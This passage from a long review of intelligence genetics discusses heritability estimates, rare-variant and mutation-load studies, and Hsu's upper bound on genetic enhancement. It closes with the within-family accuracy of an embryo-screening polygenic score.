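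Howe and colleagues had found a drop for cognition too, from 0.24 (0.031) to 0.14 (0.043). Tan and colleagues did not replicate it, and suggest that the earlier study may have been affected by including many poorly imputed variants. For the first UK Biobank test, van den Berg and colleagues estimated 0.21 (0.094) from direct effects and 0.23 (0.009) from ordinary ones. These estimates agree with Tan and colleagues' result, but the error on the direct estimate is so large that they are also consistent with a substantial drop.

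Two lists of effects can have the same total but differ on individual variants. When Tan and colleagues compared direct effects on cognitive performance with ordinary GWAS effects across the genome, allowing for sampling error, the correlation was only 0.543 (0.036). With LD score regression, which removes much of the influence of population structure, it was 0.975 (0.045). They conclude that population structure probably causes most of the difference. The variants with the strongest associations are likely to be the least affected, but a list of improvements based on uncorrected GWAS effects across the whole genome would contain many errors.

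In the family data, ordinary effects on cognitive performance tended to be smaller than direct ones, although genetic nurture and assortative mating should make them larger. Selective volunteering could explain this. If people who reason well are more likely to take part, a volunteer with few favourable alleles probably had a favourable background. Good genes and good backgrounds would then go together less often among volunteers than in the population, and their effects would partly cancel out.

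The UK Biobank results support this explanation. In the group who took the first test, direct effects correlated at −0.54 with the effects of untransmitted alleles. The correlation shrank to −0.28 when van den Berg and colleagues included people tested later, and was no longer distinguishable from zero once they added people with imputed scores.

Other evidence also suggests that many of the associations are causal. Lee and Morris (2025), reviewing genetic research on intelligence, cite a study in which a score built from many variants kept about 80% of its effect on IQ after researchers controlled for the parents' scores. They also argue that the variants don't act mainly through something superficial, such as good looks that win a child more attention from teachers. The strongest associations tend to lie near genes involved in developing the nervous system and regulating the connections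 between neurons. Lee and Morris conclude that researchers can cautiously rely on existing GWAS results for IQ.

### Explaining the gap

Geneticists call the gap between family estimates and DNA estimates "missing heritability". It was once much wider. According to *Missing Heritability*, twin studies attributed about 40% of the variation in educational attainment to genes, while the first genome-wide studies accounted for only 2 percentage points.

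For intelligence, much of the remaining gap comes from comparing different tests. If scores on the UK Biobank test correlate at 0.6 from one occasion to the next, about 40% of the variation in a single score is noise, which genetic differences can't account for. Dividing the SNP heritability of 0.23 by 0.6 gives about 0.38 for whatever the test measures consistently. This correction is rough, because some changes between sittings are real changes in ability. It also doesn't adjust for the differences between a short reasoning test and a full IQ test.

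An older study avoided the problem by making both estimates with the same measures in the same sample at the same age. *Common DNA Markers Can Account for More Than Half* reports a heritability for general cognitive ability of 0.35 from common variants and 0.46 from twins, a gap of only 0.11, although the uncertainty was large.

Rarer variants account for some of the heritability that common variants miss. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed whole genomes from 347,630 unrelated UK Biobank volunteers. They used GREML on about 40 million variants whose rarer allele made up more than 0.01% of copies. They also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database, so both figures for fluid intelligence come from the same test. The last column of the table below divides each estimate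 by 0.6 to allow for test error.

| What the estimate covers | As measured | Allowing for test error |
|---|---|---|
| Common variants, from van den Berg and colleagues | 0.23 (0.01) | 0.38 |
| All variants above 0.01%, from Wainschtein and colleagues | 0.328 (0.027) | 0.55 |
| Resemblance between relatives, from Wainschtein and colleagues | 0.405 (0.036) | 0.68 |

Even the estimate from relatives is only 0.405 on this test, so most of the gap between 0.23 and the usual family estimates of 0.6 to 0.8 comes from the test and from rarer variants, and little remains unexplained. The difference between 0.328 and 0.405 could be due to chance (P = 0.084), and the data are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from zero to about 0.17.

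The whole-genome estimate compares unrelated people, so it does not isolate direct effects. Wainschtein and colleagues found that fine-scale geography inflated the results for fluid intelligence and education. They corrected for this using volunteers' birthplaces, but genetic nurture could still contribute to the estimate. No family-based study of intelligence has yet been as precise.

If part of the gap is real, structural variants may help explain it. These are insertions, deletions and rearrangements of at least 50 DNA letters, and the sequencing method used in UK Biobank misses many of them. Nguyen, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural variants contribute substantially to complex trait heritability*, examined 105 traits and found that structural variants had a disproportionate influence on 31. In those 31 traits, structural variants accounted for an average of 10.1% of the heritability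 from common variants. They also tended to matter more in traits with a wider gap between SNP and twin estimates.

If structural variants raised the whole-genome estimate for fluid intelligence by 10%, it would go from 0.33 to 0.36. The gain could be smaller, because many structural variants lie so close to ordinary ones that the estimate already includes some of their effects.

Variants with frequencies below 0.01% seem less promising. When Wainschtein and colleagues included them, estimates changed by about 6% on average across traits, sometimes downwards. They advise caution because the method is unreliable for such rare variants. Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, found that ultra-rare variants contribute little to height, body mass index and waist-to-hip ratio, though intelligence could be different.

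Another explanation is that family studies overestimate heritability, so that less is missing than they suggest. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a blog post critical of high estimates, argues that studies based on kinship mix genetic influence with an unknown amount of environmental influence. It points to three methods that better separate the two:

- sibling regression
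- GREML on whole genomes
- relatedness disequilibrium regression, which uses random differences in how much DNA people share, given how closely related their parents are

Applied to different sets of traits in different populations, each gives an average heritability of around 30%.

That is strong evidence against assuming that genes explain most of the variation in every trait. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the average covers many unrelated traits and the post warns that estimates for any single trait are often very uncertain. The whole-genome estimate for fluid intelligence is close to the 30% average before correcting for test error, but well above it afterwards.

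According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, people on both sides of the dispute agree that the whole-genome study settles it, but each side thinks it won. One side can point out that, across 34 traits, measured variants captured about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, which suggests that little heritability is missing. The other can point out that the estimates from relatives were themselves often lower than those from twin studies, which suggests that there was less heritability to find. Young had warned in 2019 that sequencing more DNA would not remove methodological problems.

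### How much remains unassigned

The evidence that intelligence is highly polygenic is among the firmest in human genetics. As samples grew, the number of lead variants rose from 92 to 620, and each has a very small effect. If a few common variants controlled the trait, even modest studies would find most of them and larger ones would add little. The family studies show that much of the combined signal is causal.

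The number of variants involved is much less clear. The 620 lead variants are only those with effects large enough to detect. If each explained 0.01% of the variation in scores, together they would account for about 6%, less than half the 16% that common variants contribute in the same data. Most of the variants behind that 16% are therefore still unidentified. Hsu's figure of 10,000 is compatible with these results, but nobody has identified that many variants.

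For a single score on the UK Biobank test, variants with frequencies above 0.01% account for about 33% of the variation and test error for about 40%. The remaining 27% or so includes environmental influences and any genetic influence that the whole-genome study missed. If the true heritability of what the test measures is between 0.6 and 0.8, genes should explain 36 to 48% of the variation in a single score, so 3 to 15 percentage points of the remainder would be genetic. If the critics are right that family studies overestimate heritability, the genetic part of the remainder could be zero.

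## Testing the mutation-load and rare-variant explanations

Replacing a person's rare variants with the versions most people have would raise intelligence a lot only if those variants now lower it a lot. In the whole-genome data, variants with frequencies between 0.01% and 1% seem to explain roughly 10% of the variation in scores, so mutation load is probably not the main reason people differ. Removing the load could still raise intelligence a lot. If everyone carried hundreds of slightly harmful mutations, and nearly the same number of them, the load would explain little of the difference between people, but removing it would help everyone.

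### Why harmful variants stay rare

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to be healthier and live longer, so natural selection should remove variants that lower intelligence, but new mutations keep replacing them.

Suppose that in each generation a fraction *μ* of the healthy copies of some stretch of DNA mutate into a harmful version, and that carriers of the harmful version have on average a fraction *s* fewer children than other people. If the harmful version makes up a small fraction *q* of all copies, mutation adds about *μ* to that fraction each generation and selection removes about *s* × *q*. The frequency stops changing when the two are equal:

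*μ* = *s* × *q*, so *q* = *μ* / *s*

*The effect of paternal age on offspring intelligence and personality* (Arslan, Penke and colleagues, 2013) cites estimates of 63 to 70 new mutations per child. A child inherits 6 billion DNA letters, so that is about one mutation per 90 million letters. Under mutation–selection balance, where new mutations replace the copies that selection removes, a mutation at one letter that reduces its carriers' number of children by 1% should settle at a frequency of about 1 in 900,000. If the reduction is 0.1%, the frequency should be about 1 in 90,000. For the frequency to settle at 1%, the reduction would have to be about one child in a million, which is so small that chance would affect the mutation's frequency more than selection does.

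Recessive mutations, which do harm only in people who inherit two copies, can become much more common. The probability of having two copies is *q*², so mutation and selection balance when *μ* = *s* × *q*². If people with two copies have 1% fewer children, the mutation would settle at a frequency of about 1 in 1,000.

By similar reasoning, a person's mutation load, the total number of harmful mutations they carry, equals the number of new ones per generation multiplied by the number of generations each one lasts. Maxwell, in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, retells the geneticist Hermann Muller's analogy of a delivery company that buys two trucks a year, keeps each for three years, and so has a fleet of six. One estimate cited by Arslan and colleagues is 2.2 new harmful mutations per person. If each reduces a carrier's number of children by 1%, it lasts about 100 generations, and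 the average person carries 220. Muller estimated that the average person carries eight, while a recent estimate that Maxwell cites is 12,000 to 13,000, mostly with much smaller effects. The total depends heavily on how mild a mutation can be and still count as harmful.

Under this balance, an allele's rarity is a clue that it is harmful, so spell-checking can simply replace every very rare allele with the usual one. Many of the replacements would make no difference, but few would make things worse. This approach would be useless for common variants. If 40% of copies have one letter and 60% have another, we can tell almost nothing from the frequencies about which is better for intelligence.

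The rule has a weakness even for rare variants, because selection acts on how many children people have, not on how well they think. A mutation that causes heart disease could be just as rare as one that impairs memory. Maxwell adds that a mutation's harm depends on the environment. Type 1 diabetes used to kill children, but where insulin is cheap it may hardly affect how many children a person has. Maxwell was criticising a claim by the geneticist Michael Lynch that relaxed selection is lowering human physical and mental performance by 1% per generation. Two papers that Lynch cited assumed that mutation load lowers intelligence and then estimated by how much. To show that mutation load lowers intelligence, researchers have to compare people's mutations with their test scores.

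### Counting rare variants

Marioni, Penke and colleagues (2014) made that comparison in *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants is not associated*. They studied two groups of Scots, born in 1921 and 1936. Nearly all had taken the same intelligence test at age 11 and took it again at about 79 and 70, respectively. The researchers examined the exome, the roughly 1% of the genome that codes for proteins, with an array, which checks a fixed list of known variants. They counted each person's alleles that alter a protein and have a frequency of 1% or less. The average was about 185.

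The number of rare alleles did not predict scores at either age. Among 446 people born in 1921, each additional rare allele was associated with a childhood score 0.047 points lower (standard error 0.034), and among 940 born in 1936 the difference was close to zero (0.023). Changing the cut-off to 5% did not alter the result.

These results also limit how much the counted variants could matter. Pooling the two childhood estimates gives a loss of about 0.016 points per allele, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.053 to a gain of 0.022. At a loss of 0.053 points each, 185 alleles would lower scores by about 10 points on a test whose SD among all Scottish children was about 16. Removing all of these alleles would therefore raise IQ, which has an SD of 15, by at most about 9 points. The alleles need not be equally harmful, because the slope reflects their average effect.

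The limit applies only to variants on the array, which its designers took from the exomes of about 12,000 people. A mutation found in one copy out of 900,000 would usually be missing from that list. Most of the variants Marioni and colleagues tested were therefore too common to be the mutations the theory is about. Their volunteers were also healthier and cleverer than average, which may have hidden some of the harm.

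Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015), in *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*, used the same kind of array at the other end of the range, comparing 1,409 gifted Americans with 3,253 people from the general population. They chose gifted participants whose college entrance exam scores at age 12 put them in about the top 0.03% of the population. They give the group's typical IQ as above 170, but on a bell curve the top 0.03% begins at about 151, and a later paper on the same group, *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence*, puts the cut-off at 147.

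Spain and colleagues found no clear, repeatable association between high intelligence and any single variant, or between high intelligence and the rare variants in any one gene. But they had an 80% chance of detecting a variant only if it explained at least 0.15% of the variation in intelligence, which is a large share for one variant.

Spain and colleagues did find an indirect sign of mutation load. Among 467 rare variants with weak evidence of an association, those more frequent in the gifted group outnumbered the others by 3.4 to 1. Because the two groups differed in size, randomly reshuffling people between them produced an average ratio of 6.4 to 1. The observed ratio was therefore lower than chance would produce, as one would expect if rare variants more often lower intelligence than raise it. The researchers warn that a difference in ancestry between the groups could have caused the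 same pattern.

### Older fathers

A father passes on about two more new mutations for each year of his age. If new mutations lower intelligence, the children of older fathers should score slightly worse than their parents' intelligence would predict.

Early results seemed to support this. Arslan and colleagues recount that Malaspina's team studied 44,175 Israeli conscripts and found slightly lower scores among those with the youngest and oldest fathers. Another group found a similar association in 33,437 children, but much of it disappeared when Edwards and Roff reanalysed the data and adjusted for the mothers' education and other family differences. Svensson's team studied the largest sample, 155,875 Swedish pupils, and found no tendency for the children of older fathers to do worse at school.

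None of these studies had measured the parents' intelligence. Arslan and colleagues measured it in most of the 1,898 families of twins they studied in Minnesota. Before they adjusted for it, children scored 0.12 SDs higher for each additional decade of the father's age, because cleverer people tended to have children later. After the adjustment, the estimate was −0.04 SDs per decade (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.01). When they also adjusted for birth order, birth weight and birth complications, the estimate was −0.01.

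This test could miss even a very large mutation load. Suppose that the average load lowers IQ by 45 points, or 3 SDs, and that harmful mutations last 100 generations. New mutations then replace a hundredth of the load in each generation, so all of a child's new mutations together lower IQ by 0.45 points. A father who is ten years older passes on about 20 mutations beyond the usual 70, which lowers the child's IQ by another 0.13 points. The margin of error in the Minnesota study was about ±0.75 points. Paternal-age studies can therefore rule out new mutations as a major cause of differences in intelligence, but they provide very little evidence about the load accumulated over many generations.

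### Inbreeding

When parents are related, their child can inherit the same stretch of an ancestor's DNA from both of them. Any recessive allele in that stretch is then present in two copies and has its full effect. If recessive alleles were as likely to raise intelligence as to lower it, inbreeding would not change average intelligence. A lower average among inbred children therefore implies that most of these alleles are harmful.

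Cognitive ability does appear to fall with inbreeding. *Associations of autozygosity with a broad range of human phenotypes* tested whether 100 traits were associated with the share of a person's genome made up of long stretches inherited identically from both parents. It found associations with 32, including lower cognitive ability and less education. According to *Relationships between estimated autozygosity and complex traits in the UK Biobank*, selection removes recessive mutations less efficiently than others, so the harmful alleles that remain in a population tend to be recessive.

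A study of Saudi children, *Genome-Wide Homozygosity Mapping Reveals Genes Associated With Cognitive Ability in Children*, reports a slope much too steep to extrapolate. Among children with many stretches of DNA inherited identically from both parents and many large deletions or duplications, each additional 1% of the genome in such stretches was associated with an IQ 2.2 points lower. If the slope continued, a child with two identical copies of the whole genome would lose 221 points, which makes no sense on the IQ scale. Families in which cousins marry may also differ in wealth or schooling, which could account for part of the association.

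Inbreeding studies are good evidence that people carry harmful mutations that affect the brain, but much weaker evidence that repairing them would help a typical volunteer. Someone whose parents are not closely related has only one copy of most of the recessive mutations they carry. A single copy does almost no harm, so removing it would bring almost no benefit.

### Sequencing finds the damage

Sequencing reads the DNA itself, so, unlike an array, it can find a mutation that only one person in a sample carries. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of variant in the exome. A protein-truncating variant cuts a gene's protein short and usually disables that copy of the gene. A missense variant changes one building block of the protein. A synonymous variant changes the DNA but not the protein, which makes it a useful control.

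Once researchers had sequenced enough exomes, they found the negative effect of mutation burden that Marioni and colleagues had looked for. *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* describes a study in which Ganna's team examined 14,133 people in Sweden, Estonia and Finland. Each ultra-rare damaging mutation in a gene that rarely tolerates damage was associated with about three months less education.

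In *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) used the exomes of more than 450,000 UK Biobank volunteers to count variants with frequencies below 0.001%. People with more truncating or missense variants had less education, slower reactions and lower scores on a reasoning test. For truncating variants, each of these associations had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁷.

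Synonymous variants served as a control because they should have no effect, but people with more of them had slightly more education. This suggests that ancestry or family background can affect variant counts. Synonymous variant counts were not associated with reaction time or reasoning, so the results for those two measures are easier to trust.

Chen and colleagues also identified eight individual genes. About one volunteer in 1,900 had a truncating variant in *KDM5B*, and these people averaged 1.5 fewer years of schooling than others. A typical common variant linked to education changes schooling by 1.4 weeks per copy. Common variants still explained more of the variation in education, because everyone carries many of them. A polygenic score explained 1.3% of the variation, while carrying a damaging truncating or missense variant explained 0.2%.

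The effects of rare and common variants appeared to be additive. A damaging variant was associated with about the same loss whether a person's polygenic score was high or low. *Genetic modifiers of rare variants in monogenic developmental disorder loci* (Kingdom, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the harm from two to five damaging variants added up, and that a high polygenic score for education could partly offset it.

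*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures for estimating the gain from repair. The researchers estimated *g* from four short tests in 75,188 UK Biobank volunteers who had no diagnosis of schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability. Then, in the 3,162 genes where selection removes disabling mutations most strongly, they looked for variants with at most five copies among almost 400,000 people.

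Each truncating variant in these genes was associated with a *g* score 0.071 SDs lower (about 1.1 IQ points), and each damaging missense variant with a score 0.040 SDs lower (about 0.6 points). Variants that occurred in 6 to 50 copies had no detectable effect, as mutation–selection balance predicts if the most harmful mutations are the rarest.

About 15.8% of the volunteers had at least one of these truncating variants, and 20.5% had at least one of the missense variants. If the variants are scattered among people at random, the average person has 0.17 of the truncating kind and 0.23 of the missense kind. The average loss is then:

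(0.17 × 0.071) + (0.23 × 0.040) = 0.021 SDs, or about 0.3 IQ points

Repairing all this damage in everyone would raise the average IQ by about a third of a point. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the tests were short and imprecise, and people with damaging variants are less likely to volunteer or to finish the tests.

### Twenty-six genes, and what repairing one is worth

The largest list of individual genes comes from van den Berg and colleagues, who also produced the largest study of common variants. They used measured and imputed reasoning scores from 438,285 people to look for genes in which variants with frequencies below 0.001% were associated with the scores. They found 26, compared with five when they used measured scores alone. In all 26, the rare variants were associated with lower scores, mostly by about 0.25 to 1 SD per carrier.

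Several checks suggest that most of these genes affect cognition. Fourteen were already known to cause developmental disorders. The associations hardly changed when the team left out people with a recorded diagnosis. In two other groups, both of British children, truncating variants in these genes were again associated with lower scores, although the groups were too small to test each gene separately. The sizes of the effects are less certain, because estimates that barely pass a statistical threshold tend to be too large.

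*ANKRD12* is a real example of a gene with a large effect on very few people. The researchers found 154 people with a truncating variant in this gene, or one in about 2,800. Carriers scored 0.499 SDs lower on average, which corresponds to about 7.5 IQ points. The share of variation that the gene explains is the proportion of carriers multiplied by the square of the effect:

(154 / 438,285) × 0.499² ≈ 0.00009, or 0.009%

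That is about a seventeenth of what Spain and colleagues had a good chance of detecting. The average gain from repairing *ANKRD12* in everyone is 0.0026 IQ points, the proportion of carriers multiplied by the effect per carrier. Only carriers would benefit, by about 7.5 points each if the estimate is right and the repair works.

A common variant can explain just as much variation and be a far better target. If its two alleles are equally frequent, it would need to change IQ by only 0.2 points per copy to do so. The average person lacks one of the two favourable copies, so giving everyone both would raise average IQ by 0.2 points, about 75 times the gain from repairing *ANKRD12*. This change would help three quarters of people, though each only slightly.

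The table compares the average gains from three kinds of repair.

| Damage repaired | People who carry it | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating variants in *ANKRD12* | 1 in 2,800 | 0.003 |
| Rare damaging variants in any of the 26 genes | About 1 in 200 | Less than 0.1 |
| The variants that Fenner and colleagues counted | About 1 in 3 | 0.3 |

### How the effects change with age and ability

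Rare variants might still matter more at some ages or ability levels than these averages suggest. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, using IQ scores from 6,495 British children at ages 4, 8 and 16. The researchers imputed some of these scores.

They could not estimate the effect of each rare variant separately, so they weighted each gene by how strongly natural selection removes disabling mutations from it. A child's rare-variant burden was the sum of the weights of the genes in which that child had a damaging variant with a frequency below 0.1%. The weights make sense because, in UK Biobank, disabling mutations lower reasoning scores more in genes under stronger selection. This UK Biobank result is some of the best evidence that mutation load affects intelligence.

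A high burden of rare truncating variants lowered the children's IQ less at 16 than at 4, while a polygenic score for education, which is based on common variants, predicted IQ better at 16. Both trends also appeared when Malawsky and colleagues compared children with their own parents, so family background probably does not explain them. They suggest that some children with damaging variants have early health problems, such as poor hearing or heart defects, and catch up after treatment. The developing brain may also compensate for the loss of a single gene.

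At age 4, truncating variants did the most harm among children who scored low. Their effect at the 5th percentile (an IQ of about 75) was 3.9 times as large as at the 95th (about 125). By age 16, the effects at these two percentiles did not clearly differ. The effect of common variants grew mainly in the upper half of the IQ range.

Rare damaging variants appear to explain less of the variation in IQ in adults than in young children, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to enhance adults. Damaging truncating and missense variants explained 1.4% of the variation at age 4, and Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% for all rare coding variants in adults. The study is limited by the small number of children who took the test at age 4. Tests at that age are also less reliable, but that should make every genetic effect look weaker at 4 than at 16, and the effect of rare variants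 looked stronger.

The children's data also suggest why the most damaging mutations add little to the total load. In genes that rarely tolerate damage, inherited truncating variants explained 3.5 times as much variation as new ones did. Together, the two amount to 4.5 generations' worth of new mutations, which implies that each mutation lasts only about four or five generations on average. Malawsky and colleagues think they overestimated the contribution of new mutations, which would make the true figure longer. Even so, mutations that disappear this fast cannot build up to large numbers.

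### The load that a gain of several SDs would require

Repairing mutations could produce a far more intelligent mind only if most of the mutation load lay in variants that researchers have not yet tied to intelligence. A short calculation shows how large the load would have to be.

Suppose that the average person carries *L* harmful alleles and that each lowers intelligence by *d* SDs. Removing them all gains *L* × *d*. If the alleles are rare and people inherit them independently, the number per person has a variance of about *L*, so the load explains a share *V* = *L* × *d*² of the variation in intelligence. Combining the two equations gives:

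gain = √(*V* × *L*)

The gain can therefore be large even when *V* is small, as long as people carry enough harmful alleles. The table shows how many are needed for gains of 3 SDs (45 IQ points) and 10 SDs (150 points).

| Variation explained by the load | Alleles needed for 3 SDs | Loss per allele | Alleles needed for 10 SDs | Loss per allele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 0.05 points | 10,000 | 0.015 points |
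| 10% | 90 | 0.5 points | 1,000 | 0.15 points |
| 30% | 30 | 1.5 points | 333 | 0.45 points |

Some alleles surely do more harm than others, so the average person would need to carry even more of them to produce the same gain.

A believer in mutation load can point out that these numbers are not absurd. With 2.2 new harmful mutations per generation, each lasting 100 generations, each person would carry 220. If all of these affected intelligence and together explained 10% of its variation, repairing them all would raise intelligence by 4.7 SDs, or 70 IQ points. The studies of older fathers could not have detected such a load, and most of its mutations would have been too rare for the arrays to detect.

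Repairing the entire mutation load would also help people who are already brilliant. Someone with an IQ of 145 is 3 SDs above average. If the load explains 10% of the variation, a lighter load accounts for only 0.3 of those 3 SDs on average, and that person would still gain 4.4 SDs from a complete repair.

The weak point is the assumption that all 220 mutations affect intelligence. If only a tenth of them do and they still explain 10% of the variation, the gain falls to about 1.5 SDs. We also don't know that rare variants explain 10% of the variation by doing harm. The whole-genome estimate measures how much rare variants contribute to differences between people, but not whether the rarer allele is usually the worse one. It also provides little information about the very rarest variants.

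Sceptics have a stronger argument from sequencing data. The variants that Fenner and colleagues counted each lower intelligence by 0.6 to 1.1 IQ points, which is about the effect per allele that the table requires. But the average person carries only 0.4 of them, far fewer than the table's 30 or 90. For the total to reach 3 SDs, all other rare variants together would have to lower intelligence about 140 times as much as these do.

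That is possible, because Fenner and colleagues counted only the most clearly damaging changes in about 3,000 genes, and 99% of the genome lies outside the exome. Marioni and colleagues suggested that rare variants with moderate effects might be found in DNA that does not code for proteins. The most direct test would be to count those variants in whole genomes and compare the counts with scores on good intelligence tests. Until someone does this, a gain of several SDs from repair is a hypothesis with no direct support. The damage measured so far amounts to about a third of an IQ point for the average person.

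### Rare variants that raise intelligence

If some rare variants made people much cleverer, engineers could copy them instead of only repairing damage. None of these studies identified one. Rare variants lowered cognitive performance in all eight genes that Chen and colleagues identified and in all 26 that van den Berg and colleagues identified. If disabling a gene were as likely to help as to harm, the chance of all 26 results being harmful would be about one in 67 million.

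The methods would have detected a variant that raised scores by half an SD as easily as *ANKRD12*, if it had as many carriers, so they don't explain this pattern. A more likely reason is that most of the variants in these studies break or damage a protein, and random damage rarely improves a complex system. Helpful rare variants could still exist among milder changes to proteins or outside the exome, where researchers have looked less thoroughly.

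Very intelligent people don't seem to owe their ability to special mutations either. According to *Genetics and intelligence differences*, a study of 11,000 pairs of twins found a heritability of 0.50 for high intelligence (the top 15% of scores), compared with 0.55 for the rest of the range. In military test results from 3 million Swedish men, high intelligence ran in families about as strongly as intelligence in general. This fits the additive model, in which very intelligent people have more of the same favourable alleles that everyone else has.

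## Calculating the largest possible gain and the gain within reach

If very intelligent people simply have more of the same favourable alleles that everyone else carries, someone with all of them should be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Hsu calculates that this person would be about 100 SDs above average, but his own assumptions about how common the alleles are give a figure closer to 30. The gain possible today is tiny by comparison. Choosing the best of ten embryos with one of the most accurate genetic scores yet reported would add about 6 IQ points.

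### From DNA differences to 100 standard deviations

In 2014 researchers could not yet identify the variants that affect intelligence, so Hsu tried to estimate their number indirectly. He reasoned that two people with very different abilities should differ at slightly more sites in their DNA than two people with similar abilities. In data on several thousand people, pairs differed at about 40 more sites for each SD of difference in their cognitive ability. The figure for height was about the same.

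A simple model turns that figure into an estimate of the number of variants. The model assumes that the rarer allele at each of *N* sites has a frequency of *p* and slightly lowers ability. The average person then has *pN* of these alleles, and the number varies between people with an SD of about √(*pN*). If one SD of ability corresponds to 40 alleles, *pN* is 40², or 1,600. Hsu took *p* to be 0.1 to 0.2, which puts *N* between 8,000 and 16,000, or roughly 10,000.

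He also noticed that pairs of low scorers differed at more sites than pairs of high scorers. We would expect this if the rarer allele is usually the worse one, because two people seldom carry the same rare alleles, so each additional one tends to add a difference. But differences in ancestry could produce the same pattern.

Hsu was looking for a shift of 40 sites in a very noisy measurement. A typical pair of people differed at about 261,000 of the tested sites, give or take 1,500. Averaging over a million independent pairs would have reduced the noise to 1.5 sites, but a few thousand people provide far fewer independent pairs. He estimated the remaining noise at 50 to 100 sites, which is larger than the shift.

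Hsu argues that the result still sets an upper limit on the number of variants, because many more than 10,000 would have produced a clear signal. The limit is looser than he suggests, because with *p* at 0.1, 100,000 variants would produce a signal of 100 sites per SD, which would hardly have stood out from noise of 50 to 100. His lower limit is more convincing. Early genome-wide studies found very few variants, so the typical effect must be small, and it takes many small effects to produce the differences we see.

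Hsu's estimate of 100 SDs from 10,000 variants leaves out allele frequency for simplicity. One SD then corresponds to about √*N* favourable alleles, or 100 for *N* = 10,000 variants. Von Neumann, whom Hsu places six SDs above average, would have had about 600 more favourable alleles than the average person. Someone with essentially all 10,000 would be about 100 SDs above average.

But the average person already has most of the favourable alleles. In Hsu's own example, where *p* is 0.1 and *N* is 10,000, the average person has only 1,000 unfavourable alleles and someone three SDs above average has 900, so one SD is about 33 alleles. Replacing all 1,000 would therefore raise ability by only about 30 SDs (1,000 ÷ 33).

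The figure of 100 would be correct if both alleles at every site were equally common. The average person would then lack 5,000 favourable alleles, one SD would be 50 alleles, and 5,000 ÷ 50 is 100. But Hsu arrived at 10,000 variants by assuming the unfavourable alleles are fairly rare, so he can't assume they are common when calculating the gain.

In his model, the largest possible gain can be calculated without knowing *N*. The average person has *pN* unfavourable alleles and one SD is √(*pN*) alleles, so the largest gain is *pN* ÷ √(*pN*) = √(*pN*) SDs, which is the number he tried to measure. A signal of 40 therefore implies a gain of about 40 SDs, with the same noise of 50 to 100. His data are compatible with almost any gain from very little to more than 100 SDs.

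None of this refutes Hsu's more modest claim that some possible genome would produce a person as far above von Neumann as von Neumann was above the average. Such a person would be 12 SDs above the average, and a gain of 30 SDs would be more than enough if the genetic effects add together.

### A general formula

Hsu counts one allele per site, but people have two copies of most sites. To account for both copies, suppose that people inherit *N* sites independently, that the unfavourable allele has frequency *q* at each site, and that replacing one unfavourable copy with a favourable one adds *a* to the trait.

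- The average person has 2*Nq* unfavourable copies, so replacing them all adds 2*Nqa*.
- The number of unfavourable copies has a variance of 2*Nq*(1 − *q*), so the SD of people's genetic values is *a*√(2*Nq*(1 − *q*)).

Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the maximum additive gain:

maximum gain = √(2*Nq* / (1 − *q*)) genetic SDs

The size of each effect cancels out. A genetic SD measures only the spread that comes from genes, which is narrower than the spread of IQ scores. To convert genetic SDs to trait SDs, we multiply by the square root of heritability. With a heritability of 50%, one genetic SD is 0.71 trait SDs, or 10.6 IQ points.

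The invented population with ten variants provides a check on the formula. With *N* at 10 and *q* at 0.5, the formula gives a gain of 4.47 genetic SDs. The genetic SD in that population was √125, or 11.2 points, so the gain is 50 points. Added to the average of 100, this matches the best possible score of 150.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 sites.

| Frequency of unfavourable allele | Unfavourable copies in average person | Gain in genetic SDs | Gain in trait SDs (heritability 50%) | Gain in IQ points |
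|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 141 | 100 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 47 | 33 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 14 | 10 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 47 |

The first row matches Hsu's 100 SDs only by coincidence. He counts one copy per site instead of two, which lowers his estimate, and treats the trait as fully heritable, which raises it by the same factor.

The gain depends so strongly on frequency because people have few unfavourable alleles to replace when those alleles are rare. When *q* is 0.001, the average person carries only 20 unfavourable copies across the 10,000 sites. For rare alleles, the formula is the same as the one for mutation load, since 2*Nq* is the number of harmful alleles the average person carries.

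Real variants also have unequal effects, which lowers the maximum. The largest possible gain depends on the sum of the effects, but the SD depends on the sum of their squares, which a few large effects can dominate. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 sites have effects ten times as large as the other 9,000. With *q* at 0.1, the maximum falls from 47 genetic SDs to 27, the same as for about 3,300 sites with equal effects. Natural selection lowers the maximum further because it tends to keep the most harmful alleles rare.

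Even after these reductions, common variants allow a theoretical gain of many SDs. The gain is far outside the human range for any realistic number of variants, because thousands of small effects mostly cancel out in living people. The formula doesn't show whether the effects would still add up in a genome where none of them cancel.

### How accurately a score predicts intelligence

Nobody can yet build the best possible genome, but companies already sell predictions based on polygenic scores, which add up a person's alleles, weighting each by its estimated effect. Researchers usually express a score's accuracy as its correlation with test results.

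For a couple choosing between embryos, only a score's accuracy within families matters. Their embryos have the same parents and would grow up in the same home, so any accuracy the score gains by picking out privileged families is of no use to them.

In April 2026 Herasight, a company that screens embryos, published a test of its polygenic score in 4,642 pairs of UK Biobank siblings who had been left out of the data used to build the score. Across families, the score correlated at 0.406 (standard error 0.009) with results on the short reasoning test. Within families, the figure was 0.355 (0.022), meaning that when one sibling's polygenic score was one SD higher, that sibling's test result was 0.355 SDs higher on average. A second test of the score, in 736 pairs of American siblings and fraternal twins aged 9 and 10, gave 0.363 (0.055).

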